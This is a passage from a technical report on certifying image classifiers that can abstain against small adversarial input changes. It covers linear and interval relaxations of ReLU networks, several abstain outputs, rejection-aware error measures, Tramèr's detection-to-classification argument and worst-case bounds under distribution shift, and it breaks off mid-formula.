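Rejectron and min-max abstention need an ERM oracle, and the polynomial methods need a simple training distribution. A neural network trained on photographs meets neither condition, but a designer can still certify it against a weaker adversary. This adversary may replace an input x only with an x′ that has the same true label and differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is now the size of the change, not a limit on error rates. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 of 255 levels. The proof concerns one fixed set of weights, so it requires no search over a class F.

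Attacks have broken most proposed detectors of altered inputs, so Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) seek a proof of robustness instead in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*. Tramèr (2021) revisited 14 detectors that had only experimental support. For 12 of them, the claimed results would imply that there is a slow classifier far more robust than any known one, so the claims were probably too optimistic.

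### The property to prove

The network computes a score for each label and one more score, z_a, for abstaining. It outputs whichever is highest, so the selector s is part of the network. For an input x with true label y, we want to prove that at every allowed x′ and for every wrong label k,

max(z_y(x′) − z_k(x′), z_a(x′) − z_k(x′)) > 0.

The two differences are the margins by which the scores for y and for abstaining exceed the score for k. If at least one margin is positive at every x′ for every wrong label k, no wrong label can have the highest score, so the network either labels x′ correctly or abstains. It may label some x′ correctly and abstain on others.

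Without an abstain output, certification only requires showing that z_y − z_k stays positive for all allowed inputs. Even this is hard to check exactly, because the scores the network can produce from those inputs form a complicated non-convex set.

### The linear relaxation of a ReLU unit

These networks consist of layers of ReLU (rectified linear) units. Each unit computes a weighted sum t of the previous layer's values and outputs r = max(0, t). The sums are linear, so only the max makes the problem non-convex. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace each max with three linear inequalities. If t lies between −1 and 1, they are

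r ≥ 0, r ≥ t and r ≤ (t + 1)/2.

The true outputs lie on a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the inequalities allow the whole triangle with those corners. The gap is largest at t = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.5. For a range from ℓ to u that crosses zero, the third inequality becomes r ≤ u(t − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), and the largest gap is −uℓ/(u − ℓ). A unit whose range does not cross zero is linear on that range and needs no relaxation.

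Minimizing z_y − z_k under these inequalities and the limits on x′ is a linear program. If the minimum is positive for every wrong label k, no allowed change can make the network mislabel x. But the program has a variable for every unit, and solving it for each input and each wrong label would take too long. Wong and Kolter therefore use the lower bound from a reasonably good dual solution, which they compute with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. They compute the ranges ℓ and u the same way, one layer at a time. On the MNIST handwritten digits, they trained a network whose test error provably stays below 5.8% for ε = 0.1.

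### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation needs less computation because it keeps only a lower and upper bound on each unit's value. Suppose two inputs lie in 0.5 ± 0.1 and 0.4 ± 0.1, and a unit computes t = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. The centre of its range is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.7. The radius uses the absolute values of the weights, 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, so t lies between 1.2 and 2.2. The method then applies the ReLU to each end of the range separately. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports that the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

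Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for how values depend on one another. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and suppose two units output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each output ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval bound on their sum is 2. But the outputs are never both positive, so their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. The triangle relaxation gives this exact maximum because its upper bounds on the two outputs are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

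This looseness can make certification fail even when the network is robust. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a tiny two-layer network. The wrong label's score minus the right label's never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust, but the interval upper bound on this difference is 0.6.

### A weighted average of two margins

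With an abstain output, it would be enough to prove that one of the two margins is positive at every x′. That asks too much of a network that labels some changed inputs and abstains on others. Take a network with a single ReLU unit, an original input x = 0, and ε = 1. The unit outputs r = max(0, x′), which lies between 0 and 1, and the scores are

z_y = 1 − 2r, z_a = 2r − 0.5 and z_k = 0.

The network gives the right label at x′ = 0 and abstains at x′ = 1. The margin of y falls as low as −1 and the margin of abstaining as low as −0.5, so neither margin is positive at every x′.

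The remedy is to fix a weight η between 0 and 1 and bound the average

η·(z_y − z_k) + (1 − η)·(z_a − z_k).

The average of the two margins cannot exceed the larger one, so wherever the average is positive, at least one margin is positive. For a fixed η, the average is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so either relaxation can bound it from below as easily as a single margin. The verifier then picks the η that gives the highest lower bound.

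In the example, the average is 1.5η − 0.5 + (2 − 4η)·r. Setting η = 1/2 removes r, so the average is 0.25 everywhere, which proves the property. This bound is exact because both margins equal 0.25 at x′ = 0.375.

The verifier has to form the average before it bounds the last layer. Computing a separate interval for each score would show only that z_y is at least −1 and z_a is at least −0.5, and no weighted average of those two bounds is positive. Gowal and colleagues already skipped the separate intervals in the last layer to tighten their bounds for ordinary networks. With an abstain output, averaging first accounts for the fact that z_a rises when z_y falls, so a high value of one score can offset a low value of the other.

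Interval bounds make the best η easy to find. The worst case puts each hidden unit at the bottom of its range if its coefficient in the average is positive, and at the top if the coefficient is negative. The lower bound is therefore concave and piecewise linear in η between 0 and 1, and its slope changes only where a coefficient changes sign. Sheikholeslami and colleagues find the exact optimum by sorting and comparing a finite list of values, which takes on the order of m log m steps for m units in the last hidden layer. In the example, the only coefficient changes sign at η = 1/2. The candidates 0, 1/2 and 1 give bounds of −0.5, 0.25 and −1, so η = 1/2 is best.

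### Why the best weight can still fail

Suppose there are only two possible inputs x′. At one, the margins of y and of abstaining are 1 and −2, and at the other they are −2 and 1. The larger margin is 1 at both, so the property holds comfortably. The weighted averages are

η − 2(1 − η) = 3η − 2 and −2η + (1 − η) = 1 − 3η.

The lower of the two is highest at η = 1/2, where both equal −0.5. The best certified value is therefore −0.5, and the proof fails even with exact margins.

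The averages fail because "either y or abstain" is not a linear condition. A linear function has the same minimum over two points as over the segment between them, and the midpoint of this segment is (−0.5, −0.5), where both margins are negative. Every convex set that contains the two real points also contains that midpoint. Minimizing the larger margin directly over the segment, without weights, also gives −0.5. In the one-unit network, the possible margins already form a segment, which passes through (0.25, 0.25) without entering the region where both are negative.

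Splitting the problem into cases can help. β-CROWN, a verifier from 2021, picks a unit whose range crosses zero and treats t ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0 separately. The unit is linear in each case, and the verifier can use a different η for each. If a split separated the two inputs above, the verifier could certify a value of 1 in both cases by using η = 1 for one and η = 0 for the other. But N such units can produce 2^N cases, so this search takes too much computation for large-scale training and is mainly used to check finished networks.

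### Training for a certificate

Interval bounds are often too loose to certify a network trained in the ordinary way, so designers train the network to make them tight. For each training input, Gowal and colleagues compute a pessimistic set of scores, with the true label's score at its lower bound and every other label's score at its upper bound, and add the loss on these scores to the ordinary loss. Training this way from the start is unstable, so they begin with only the ordinary loss and ε = 0, then gradually raise both ε and the weight of the pessimistic loss.

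During interval training, the networks adapt until the interval bounds are nearly tight. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, this training reduced the best verified error (the share of test inputs without a certificate) from 19.32% to 8.05%. Mao and colleagues explain part of the effect by analysing networks without ReLUs. With random initial weights, the tightness of the bounds decreases exponentially with depth, and interval training increases it again. The bounds are exact only if the signs of the weights meet strict conditions, which reduce accuracy on unchanged inputs.

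For a network with an abstain output, Sheikholeslami and colleagues add up three losses:

- the ordinary loss on unchanged inputs;
- the worst-case loss for the true label, which gives no credit for abstaining;
- the worst-case value of whichever is smaller, the loss for the true label or the loss for abstaining.

The training procedure replaces both worst cases with upper bounds computed by interval propagation. A network could minimize the third loss by abstaining on every input, but the other two losses would then be high. The relative weights of the losses set the trade-off between accuracy on unchanged inputs and robustness to changed ones.

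### Several abstain outputs

A network may need to reject inputs of very different kinds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with inputs on the number line. Genuine inputs cluster around 0, and twice as many adversarial inputs are split evenly between clusters around −10 and 10. With one abstain output and no hidden layer, the network can reject only the inputs on one side of a threshold, so it misses half the adversarial inputs, and about 34% of its decisions are wrong. With two abstain outputs, it can reject everything below −5 and above 5, and its error rate is about 0.45%.

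Their networks have M abstain outputs and reject an input if any of these has the highest score. The certificate now needs M + 1 weights that are not negative and add up to 1, one for y and one for each abstain output. Sorting works only for M = 1, so the verifier improves the weights step by step. It finds the hidden values that minimize the current average, then shifts weight towards the scores with the highest margins at those values. It can stop at any time, because every choice of weights gives a valid lower bound. (The theorem as printed reverses the sign of the condition, but the proof in the appendix has it right.)

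A single abstain output could serve the same purpose if the network had another layer that took the maximum of the M scores, but each extra layer loosens the intervals. In a test with 400 points, interval bounds failed to certify 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain outputs, and 21 for the equivalent three-layer network.

Adding abstain outputs can also make a network worse. In the number-line example, training may settle on a solution where both outputs reject the same side, because no small change to the weights improves it. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. With a shallow network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, results improved as M rose from 1 to 4 but worsened beyond that, and at M = 10 the network did worse than with a single abstain output.

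The remedy is to penalize the network during training whenever an abstain output's weight in the certificates, averaged over a batch of inputs, falls below a threshold. This pushes the network to use every abstain output. The penalty changes which weights the certificates use, but the bounds remain valid. With the penalty, performance was nearly the same for any M from 4 to 20, so Baharlouei and colleagues suggest setting M equal to the number of labels instead of tuning it.

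### Results on CIFAR-10

Baharlouei and colleagues compared deep networks on CIFAR-10, where a classifier that always gives the same label is wrong 90% of the time. For networks with an abstain output, the verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier could not prove that the network would either answer correctly or abstain.

| ε | Network | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
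| 8/255 | No abstain output, interval training | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | One abstain output | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several, interval bounds | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 8/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| 16/255 | No abstain output, interval training | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One abstain output | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several, interval bounds | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| 16/255 | Several, β-CROWN | 66.25% | 62.81% |

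The verified error can be lower than the clean error because an abstention on an unchanged image counts as a clean error but not as a verified one.

Adding one abstain output helps most against large input changes. At 16/255 it lowers the verified error by about 10 points and the clean error by almost 3. At 8/255 it lowers the verified error by about 5 points but raises the clean error by about the same amount. Moving from one abstain output to several gains another 2 to 3 points with interval bounds. The rest of the improvement in the β-CROWN rows comes from better verification rather than from the network.

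The comparison gives one figure per method, and gains of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence without repeated runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness can vary greatly between networks trained with different random seeds.

Baharlouei and colleagues also report that a standard gradient attack at 8/255 succeeded on 60.29% of images against their network, which had a clean error of 56.44% in that test. But an attack's success rate cannot exceed the verified error, which was 57.55% using β-CROWN. The 60.29% and 57.55% figures must therefore come from different networks or different ways of counting errors.

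All these networks date from 2023 or earlier, and they mislabel or reject more than half of the unchanged photographs. Certified training was also hard to scale. Gowal and colleagues trained a network without an abstain output on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and its verified error was 93.87% even though ε was only 1/255.

### From certified inputs to accepted error mass

Ordinary networks are usually measured by certified robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiable networks, defines this as the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at the given ε. With an abstain output, a similar count bounds the accepted error mass, which is the probability that the network accepts an input and mislabels it.

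Suppose a designer has 1,000 labelled test inputs from P and certifies 600 of them. For each of those 600, the network either gives the correct label or abstains, no matter how the adversary changes the input within ε. At most the other 400 can become accepted errors, so the accepted error mass on this test set is at most 40%.

Some of the other 400 may also be safe. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls an input a false negative if it is robust but the verifier's bound is too loose to prove it. If an attack finds an accepted error for 300 of the 400, the worst-case error rate is between 30% and 40%. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver on every test image for up to ten minutes, then tried a linear program, and counted the image as an error if neither gave an answer. This can make their verified error rates too high, but not too low.

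The same count also covers future inputs. Let Q be any distribution that results from drawing inputs from P and changing each by at most ε per coordinate. An accepted error under Q can come only from an original without a certificate, so

accepted error mass under Q ≤ probability under P that an input has no certificate.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, n fresh labelled inputs from P show with probability at least 1 − δ that

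accepted error mass under Q ≤ uncertified fraction of the sample + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A verified error of 61.45% then limits the accepted error mass to about 63%, provided nobody used those images to choose the network. The limit holds for every such Q at once, even if the adversary knows all the weights. It also holds when Q is at total variation distance 1 from P, which is possible because slightly altered images may never occur under P.

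This certificate needs labels for a sample from P and assumes only that small changes to an input do not alter its true label under f, whereas the certificate from min-max abstention needs no labels for the test inputs but assumes that f is in V.

### Abstaining when the proof fails

A network without an abstain output can also become a selective classifier if it runs a certificate on every input it receives. Wong and Kolter suggest flagging any x′ for which they cannot prove that the network gives the same label to all inputs within ε of it. Since the original x is within ε of x′, a certificate at x′ proves that both get the same label. As with the selector in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, an accepted label can then be wrong only if the network already mislabels x, so

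accepted error mass under Q ≤ error rate of h under P.

A loose bound causes more rejections, including rejections of unchanged inputs, but does not weaken this guarantee. To guarantee that no allowed change to x leads to a rejection, the network must give the same label to every input within 2ε of x, and the verifier must succeed on every changed version of x. The method also runs the verifier on every input after deployment, whereas a network with an abstain output needs only an ordinary forward pass.

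Smoothed classifiers choose the most common label among many noisy copies of an input. They abstain for a similar reason, when the leading label is not common enough for a certificate at the required confidence. *Robust Privacy* (2026) counts these cases as abstentions because leaving them out would overstate the certified guarantee.

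## How tight are network certificates, and what do they leave out?

Loose bounds make a certified error rate too high because they fail to certify some robust inputs. The rate can also be too low, because the usual method counts every rejection of a changed input as a success, however small the change.

### Relaxing one unit at a time

Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let two ReLU units output

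r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The largest possible value of r₁ + r₂ is 2. If both units are active, the total is 2x₁, and if only one is active, its output is at most 2. Interval bounds give 4, because each output can reach 2 on its own. The triangle relaxation gives

r₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and r₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2,

which add up to x₁ + 2, or at most 3. The ranges of the two sums are exact here, and each triangle is the smallest convex set that contains its unit's bent line. The remaining error of 1 comes entirely from relaxing the two units separately.

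Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that no verifier in a large family can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the tightest convex set for each unit. Taking the dual of the original problem, without relaxing the units, gives the same value. The dual splits into a small problem for each unit, which minimizes a linear function over the bent line, and a linear function has the same minimum over the bent line as over the triangle.

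To measure how much the limit matters, they solved these linear programs exactly, including two per hidden unit to find its range. This took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results on MNIST digits for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each and no abstain output. Each figure bounds the share of test images that the network mislabels after some allowed change. Attacks give lower bounds, and the other three methods give upper bounds.

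| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best relaxation | Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For the certificate | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For the certificate | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, which it reached on some images for the first two networks. It still proved that at most 34.37% of images can fool the network trained on attacked images, while the best relaxation leaves 61.59% uncertified. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust but cannot be certified by any verifier in the family.

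The barrier hardly matters for networks trained to be certified, because the best relaxation comes within 3 points of the exact answer. But this training makes networks less accurate on unchanged digits, and at ε = 0.3 the network mislabels 39.22% of them.

### Getting past the barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex set only if the verifier describes a unit by its output and its weighted sum. Inequalities that use the separate inputs can be tighter. Since x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding the two gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also tightens the relaxation of single units, and reports a fast verifier that outperforms the strongest verifier subject to the barrier.

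A verifier can also relax several units together. In the example, it could add the joint constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2. Semidefinite programs, which optimize over matrices instead of lists of numbers, account for interactions between units in a layer. Salman and colleagues note that these are sometimes tighter and sometimes looser than the linear program.

Branch and bound, the case splitting that β-CROWN uses, also removes the error here. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then r₁ is 0 and the total is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first unit is linear, but the triangle for the second still allows a total of 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Splitting that case by the sign of x₁ − x₂ lowers the bound to 2, so the example needs three cases in total.

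Splitting can also help when the certificate for an abstain output fails because it uses one weight η for all changed inputs. Tighter relaxations of the hidden units cannot fix this problem.

### How far interval training can go

Interval errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next does the same with y₁ and y₂. The results are 2x₁ and 2x₂, which lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. After twenty such layers, its range is 1,024 times too wide. The linear relaxations are exact here because there are no ReLUs. In real networks, the relaxations also lose accuracy with depth, since the range of each unit depends on relaxed values from earlier layers.

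Training can shrink interval errors, but only up to a limit. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, describe a dataset of three points on a line for which no ReLU network, whatever its shape or weights, lets interval arithmetic prove every valid robustness claim. A network with one hidden layer can satisfy all those claims, so the limit comes from interval arithmetic.

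The three-point result includes ranges that come arbitrarily close to each other, where the label has to change abruptly. The known limit is weaker when there is a gap between the ranges. A second theorem concerns points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and interval proofs that the label is correct within a distance a of each point, where a is at most 1. No network with one hidden layer allows such a proof for ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 points for a = 0.5 and 25 for a = 0.1. The theorem does not cover deeper networks. Mirman and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate a wide range of functions, so the theorems do not establish how low the verified error on photographs could go.

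### When rejecting a changed input is free

A network with an abstain output can reject any changed input and still be certified. It could therefore earn a perfect score by labelling the original images correctly and rejecting everything else near them. Its rejection rate under P would be zero, because P contains only unchanged images.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found something close to this in confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it rejected only 1.82% of unchanged digits and scored 75.50% when rejecting changed digits carried no penalty. But it rejected 99.30% of the digits under some change of at most 0.02 per pixel, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels. In a self-driving car, rejecting a slightly altered speed-limit sign could require the driver to take over.

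Their measure uses an inner radius r between 0 and ε. An input x counts as an error if either of these happens:

- the network rejects or mislabels some x′ within r of x;
- the network accepts and mislabels some x′ within ε of x.

Let E(r) be the probability of such an error for x drawn from P. At r = 0, a rejection counts as an error only if the input is unchanged. At r = ε, rejecting any allowed change to the input counts as an error, so abstaining is no better than giving a wrong label. The curve between r = 0 and r = ε shows how the result depends on which rejections count as errors.

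The curve also covers rejection penalties that decline gradually with the size of the change. Suppose the penalty for rejecting a change falls steadily from 1 at size zero to 0 at size ε, and the penalty for a wrong label is always 1. The expected worst-case loss is then a weighted average of E(r), where the weight at each r is the rate at which the rejection penalty falls there. If E(r) is 40% up to ε/2 and 60% beyond it, a linear penalty gives a loss of 50%. The penalty (1 − r/ε)², which is more lenient towards rejecting large changes, gives 45%.

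The table shows the error rates Chen and colleagues found with an ensemble of attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset. They used ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10. TRADES is a method of training on attacked images.

| Method | MNIST, E(0) | MNIST, E(0.1ε) | CIFAR-10, E(0) | CIFAR-10, E(0.1ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 16.8% | 100% | 72.3% | 100% |
| Abstain output, trained on attacks | 13.5% | 13.5% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
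| TRADES, rejects low confidence | 6.0% | 6.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TRADES, rejects inconsistent labels | 4.2% | 4.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

CCAT's result gets much worse when rejecting a slightly perturbed input counts as an error. The second row uses the design by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, but trained with attacks instead of interval bounds. Its error rate did not change when these rejections counted, so its score did not depend on them. A certified network might behave differently.

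Chen and colleagues' own method, in the last row, rejects an input if a gradient search finds a different label within a distance of 0.1 on MNIST or 0.0055 on CIFAR-10. It does well because it rejects mainly larger changes, but it does worse when those rejections are penalized. If every rejection within ε counts as an error, the network is robust to attack on only 0.4% of the MNIST digits. With the rejection loss (1 − r/ε)², its loss on MNIST was 13.0%, against 7.5% for the version that rejects low-confidence inputs. All these figures come from attacks, so the true worst-case results may be worse, and Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

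It is difficult to train a classifier directly on a loss that includes a fixed penalty for rejecting changed inputs. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) proves that, for linear classifiers, no convex training loss is calibrated to such a loss, which means that minimizing the training loss need not minimize the loss of interest.

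### From a robust classifier to a selective one

Let h be a classifier that never abstains. Choose a buffer b, and reject an input z whenever h gives a different label to some input within b of z. Chen and colleagues prove that

E(r) is at most the probability under P that h mislabels some input within distance R of x, where R is the larger of r + b and ε − b.

To see why, suppose that x counts as an error in E(r).

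1. If the selector rejects some x′ within r of x, then h gives x′ and some z within b of it different labels. At least one of these labels is wrong, and both inputs are within r + b of x.
2. If the selector accepts an x′ within r of x and h mislabels it, then h is wrong within r of x.
3. If the selector accepts an x′ within ε of x and h mislabels it, then h gives the same wrong label to everything within b of x′. Move from x′ a distance b along the straight line towards x, or stop at x if it is closer. The point reached also has the wrong label, and it is within ε − b of x.

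In every case, h mislabels an input within R of x. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two labels, but this proof works for any number of labels.

With r = 0 and b = ε/2, R is ε/2. Allowing a classifier to reject any changed input therefore doubles the change it tolerates, for example from 4/255 to 8/255. The gain is smaller if rejecting slightly changed inputs counts as an error. If h is robust up to a distance R, the best buffer is R − r, and the selective classifier tolerates changes of up to 2R − r. For R = 4/255, it tolerates 7/255 if it must label all changes up to 1/255 correctly, but there is no gain if it must label all changes up to 4/255 correctly.

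To achieve the doubling, the selector must reject unchanged inputs that lie within ε/2 of a boundary of h. It must also check whether h assigns a different label to any nearby input. A certificate, as in Wong and Kolter's method, does this safely, but Chen and colleagues' gradient search can miss such an input, so their network has no guarantee.

### Why detection is nearly as hard

Tramèr proves the converse. The proof starts with a selective classifier for which x is not an error in E(0), so it labels x correctly and rejects every change within ε that it would mislabel. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never abstains. If the selector accepts an input x̂, the new classifier returns the selective classifier's label for x̂. Otherwise, it searches for any accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and returns that input's label.

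This classifier is correct at every x̂ within ε/2 of x. The search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted input it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The argument extends to a charge for small rejections. If x is not an error in E(r), searching within (ε − r)/2 of x̂ gives the right label for every x̂ within (ε + r)/2 of x. Apart from the cost of computation, the tolerance of 2R − r is therefore the best possible guarantee from a classifier that is robust up to R. (Tramèr states the ε/2 results for any metric, but converting a classifier into a detector requires a point halfway between two inputs. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the distance comes from a norm.)

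The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing each by up to 4 levels gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. For a neural network, there is no known efficient method that always finds an accepted image. But the conversion needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that data, rather than computation, currently limits robust classifiers. Ordinary training on attacked images reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set but makes errors on new images.

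Tramèr's doubts about published detectors rest on this conversion. One detector from 2019 had a claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of Euclidean length 2.9, with rejection of a changed image counted as success. If that figure is right, there is a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector had a claimed accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST at a length of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. Most of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, not against attacks designed for them. The conversion alone does not prove any of the claims false, since a slow classifier might beat all known ones.

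Certified results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier from 2020 reached 39% at 4/255, and the network with an abstain output by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. When both perturbation sizes are doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the abstaining network 32% at 16/255. The abstain output therefore achieved about what an ordinary certified classifier would have achieved if it could reject inputs using unlimited computation, while using a fast network. Tramèr considers the comparison less informative for certificates, because unlimited computation could also certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed change.

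### Inputs that belong to no label

All these certificates start from an input with a correct label. An animal classifier may also receive an image of a house number or random noise, and any label it gives instead of abstaining is an error. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) and its follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), address certificates for such inputs.

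A bound on the network's confidence can provide one. Suppose the selector accepts an input only if the network gives some label a probability above 50%. The probability of label k is usually computed from the scores as

1/(1 + Σ exp(zⱼ − zₖ)),

where the sum runs over the other labels. The relaxations that bound margins can also bound every difference zₖ − zⱼ over all allowed changes to an unrelated image. If there are ten labels and no difference can exceed 1, no label can have a probability above 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. The selector then rejects the image and every allowed change to it. If the differences can only be shown to stay below 3, the bound is 69%, which proves nothing.

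Let U be a distribution of unrelated inputs, meaning that none of the network's labels applies to them. Suppose the verifier fails to certify rejection for 3% of 10,000 fresh inputs from U. Then Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the selector accepts at most about 4.5% of inputs from U, even after an adversary changes each one by up to ε. The sample needs no further labeling.

The bound has to come with a rejection rate under P, because a network that is never confident would satisfy it for any U. The bound also covers only the U from which the designer sampled, so a certificate for images of house numbers does not cover noise.

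## How much harm can a bounded shift of the whole distribution do?

Certificates for single inputs limit the change to each input to ε, while PQ learning allows any Q but needs strong assumptions about F or P. Another kind of guarantee limits the shift of the whole distribution, so Q can be any distribution within a stated distance of P. It bounds how badly an already fixed selective classifier could behave under the worst such Q.

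Finding the worst distribution in a set is the central task of distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and call this task "nature's subproblem". The published theorems used below concern ordinary classifiers or general losses. The extensions to selective classifiers and the worked examples are this report's own.

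### Three groups and one budget

Suppose that under P a system accepts and correctly labels 90% of inputs, accepts and mislabels 2%, and rejects 8%. The adversary may choose any Q within total variation distance 0.05 of P. Let a, e and r be the masses of these three groups under Q, and let u_a, u_e and u_r be limits on how much each group gains. The worst accepted error mass is the value of a linear program:

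maximize e, subject to

a ≤ 0.90 + u_a, e ≤ 0.02 + u_e, r ≤ 0.08 + u_r,

u_a + u_e + u_r ≤ 0.05, a + e + r = 1, and no variable negative.

The answer is 7%, because e cannot exceed 0.02 + 0.05. Maximizing r instead gives a worst rejection rate of 13%.

Three groups are enough, even with billions of possible inputs. Merging inputs into groups never increases total variation distance, so every allowed Q satisfies the program's constraints. The adversary can also reach 7% by moving 5% of the mass from correctly labelled inputs to a single input that the classifier accepts and mislabels. The bound holds even if the labelling rule changes, as long as the 0.05 limit applies to the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels.

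The adversary cannot cause 7% errors and 13% rejections at once, because both use the same budget. Errors and rejections together can rise from 10% to at most 15%. With Chow's loss and α = 0.1, the worst case is 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.078. Combining the two separate worst cases would give 0.083, which no allowed Q can reach.

This competition is useful after deployment because the rejection rate under Q can be estimated without labels. Suppose the system now rejects 12% of inputs in a large unlabelled sample. Rejections then used at least 4 points of the budget, which leaves at most 1 point for errors, so the accepted error mass is at most 3%. A higher rejection rate lowers this bound only if the shift is at most 0.05, and a rejection rate under Q above 13% would prove that the shift is larger.

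### Selective risk as a ratio

The worst selective risk is harder to find because e/(a + e) is not linear. A change of variables named after Charnes and Cooper fixes this. Let t = 1/(a + e), and multiply every variable in the program by t. With A = ta, E = te, R = tr and U for each rescaled gain, the problem becomes

maximize E, subject to A + E = 1, A + E + R = t,

A ≤ 0.90t + U_a, E ≤ 0.02t + U_e, R ≤ 0.08t + U_r,

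U_a + U_e + U_r ≤ 0.05t, and no variable negative.

Since t is a variable, this is a linear program. Its maximum is 0.07/0.92, or about 7.6%, at t = 1/0.92. For every allowed Q, e is at most 0.07 and a is at least 0.85, so the ratio is at most 7/92, which matches this maximum. Turning rejected inputs into errors would do less harm, because it also increases the accepted mass. The selective risk would then be 7/97, or about 7.2%.

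More generally, if the budget τ is no larger than the mass that P gives to correct accepted labels,

worst selective risk = selective risk under P + τ / accepted mass under P.

A selector that accepts few inputs is therefore fragile by this measure. If a system accepts only 20% of inputs and mislabels 2% of those, a shift of 0.05 can raise its selective risk to 27%. Rejecting more inputs makes the accepted labels more reliable under P, but it also shrinks the accepted group, so the same shift can raise the group's error rate by more.

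There is another way to bound the ratio, which works for any distance between distributions. The selective risk under Q is at most c exactly when

accepted error mass + c × rejection rate ≤ c.

The left side is Chow's loss with α = c. A method that bounds the worst average loss can therefore also bound selective risk by searching for the smallest c that satisfies this inequality for every allowed Q. In the example, the condition is 0.07 + 0.08c ≤ c, and the smallest c that satisfies it is again 7/92.

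### A distance that makes rare errors expensive

Under total variation distance, a budget of 0.05 adds 5 points to the accepted error mass whether the system started with 2% errors or none. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance instead. For discrete distributions its square is

H² = 1 − Σₓ √(P(x)·Q(x)).

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they share no inputs.

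Take a loss between 0 and 1 with mean μ and variance v under P. Weber and colleagues prove that its mean under any Q within Hellinger distance ρ of P is at most

μ + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)·√(2 − ρ²)·√v + ρ²(2 − ρ²)·(1 − μ − v/(1 − μ)),

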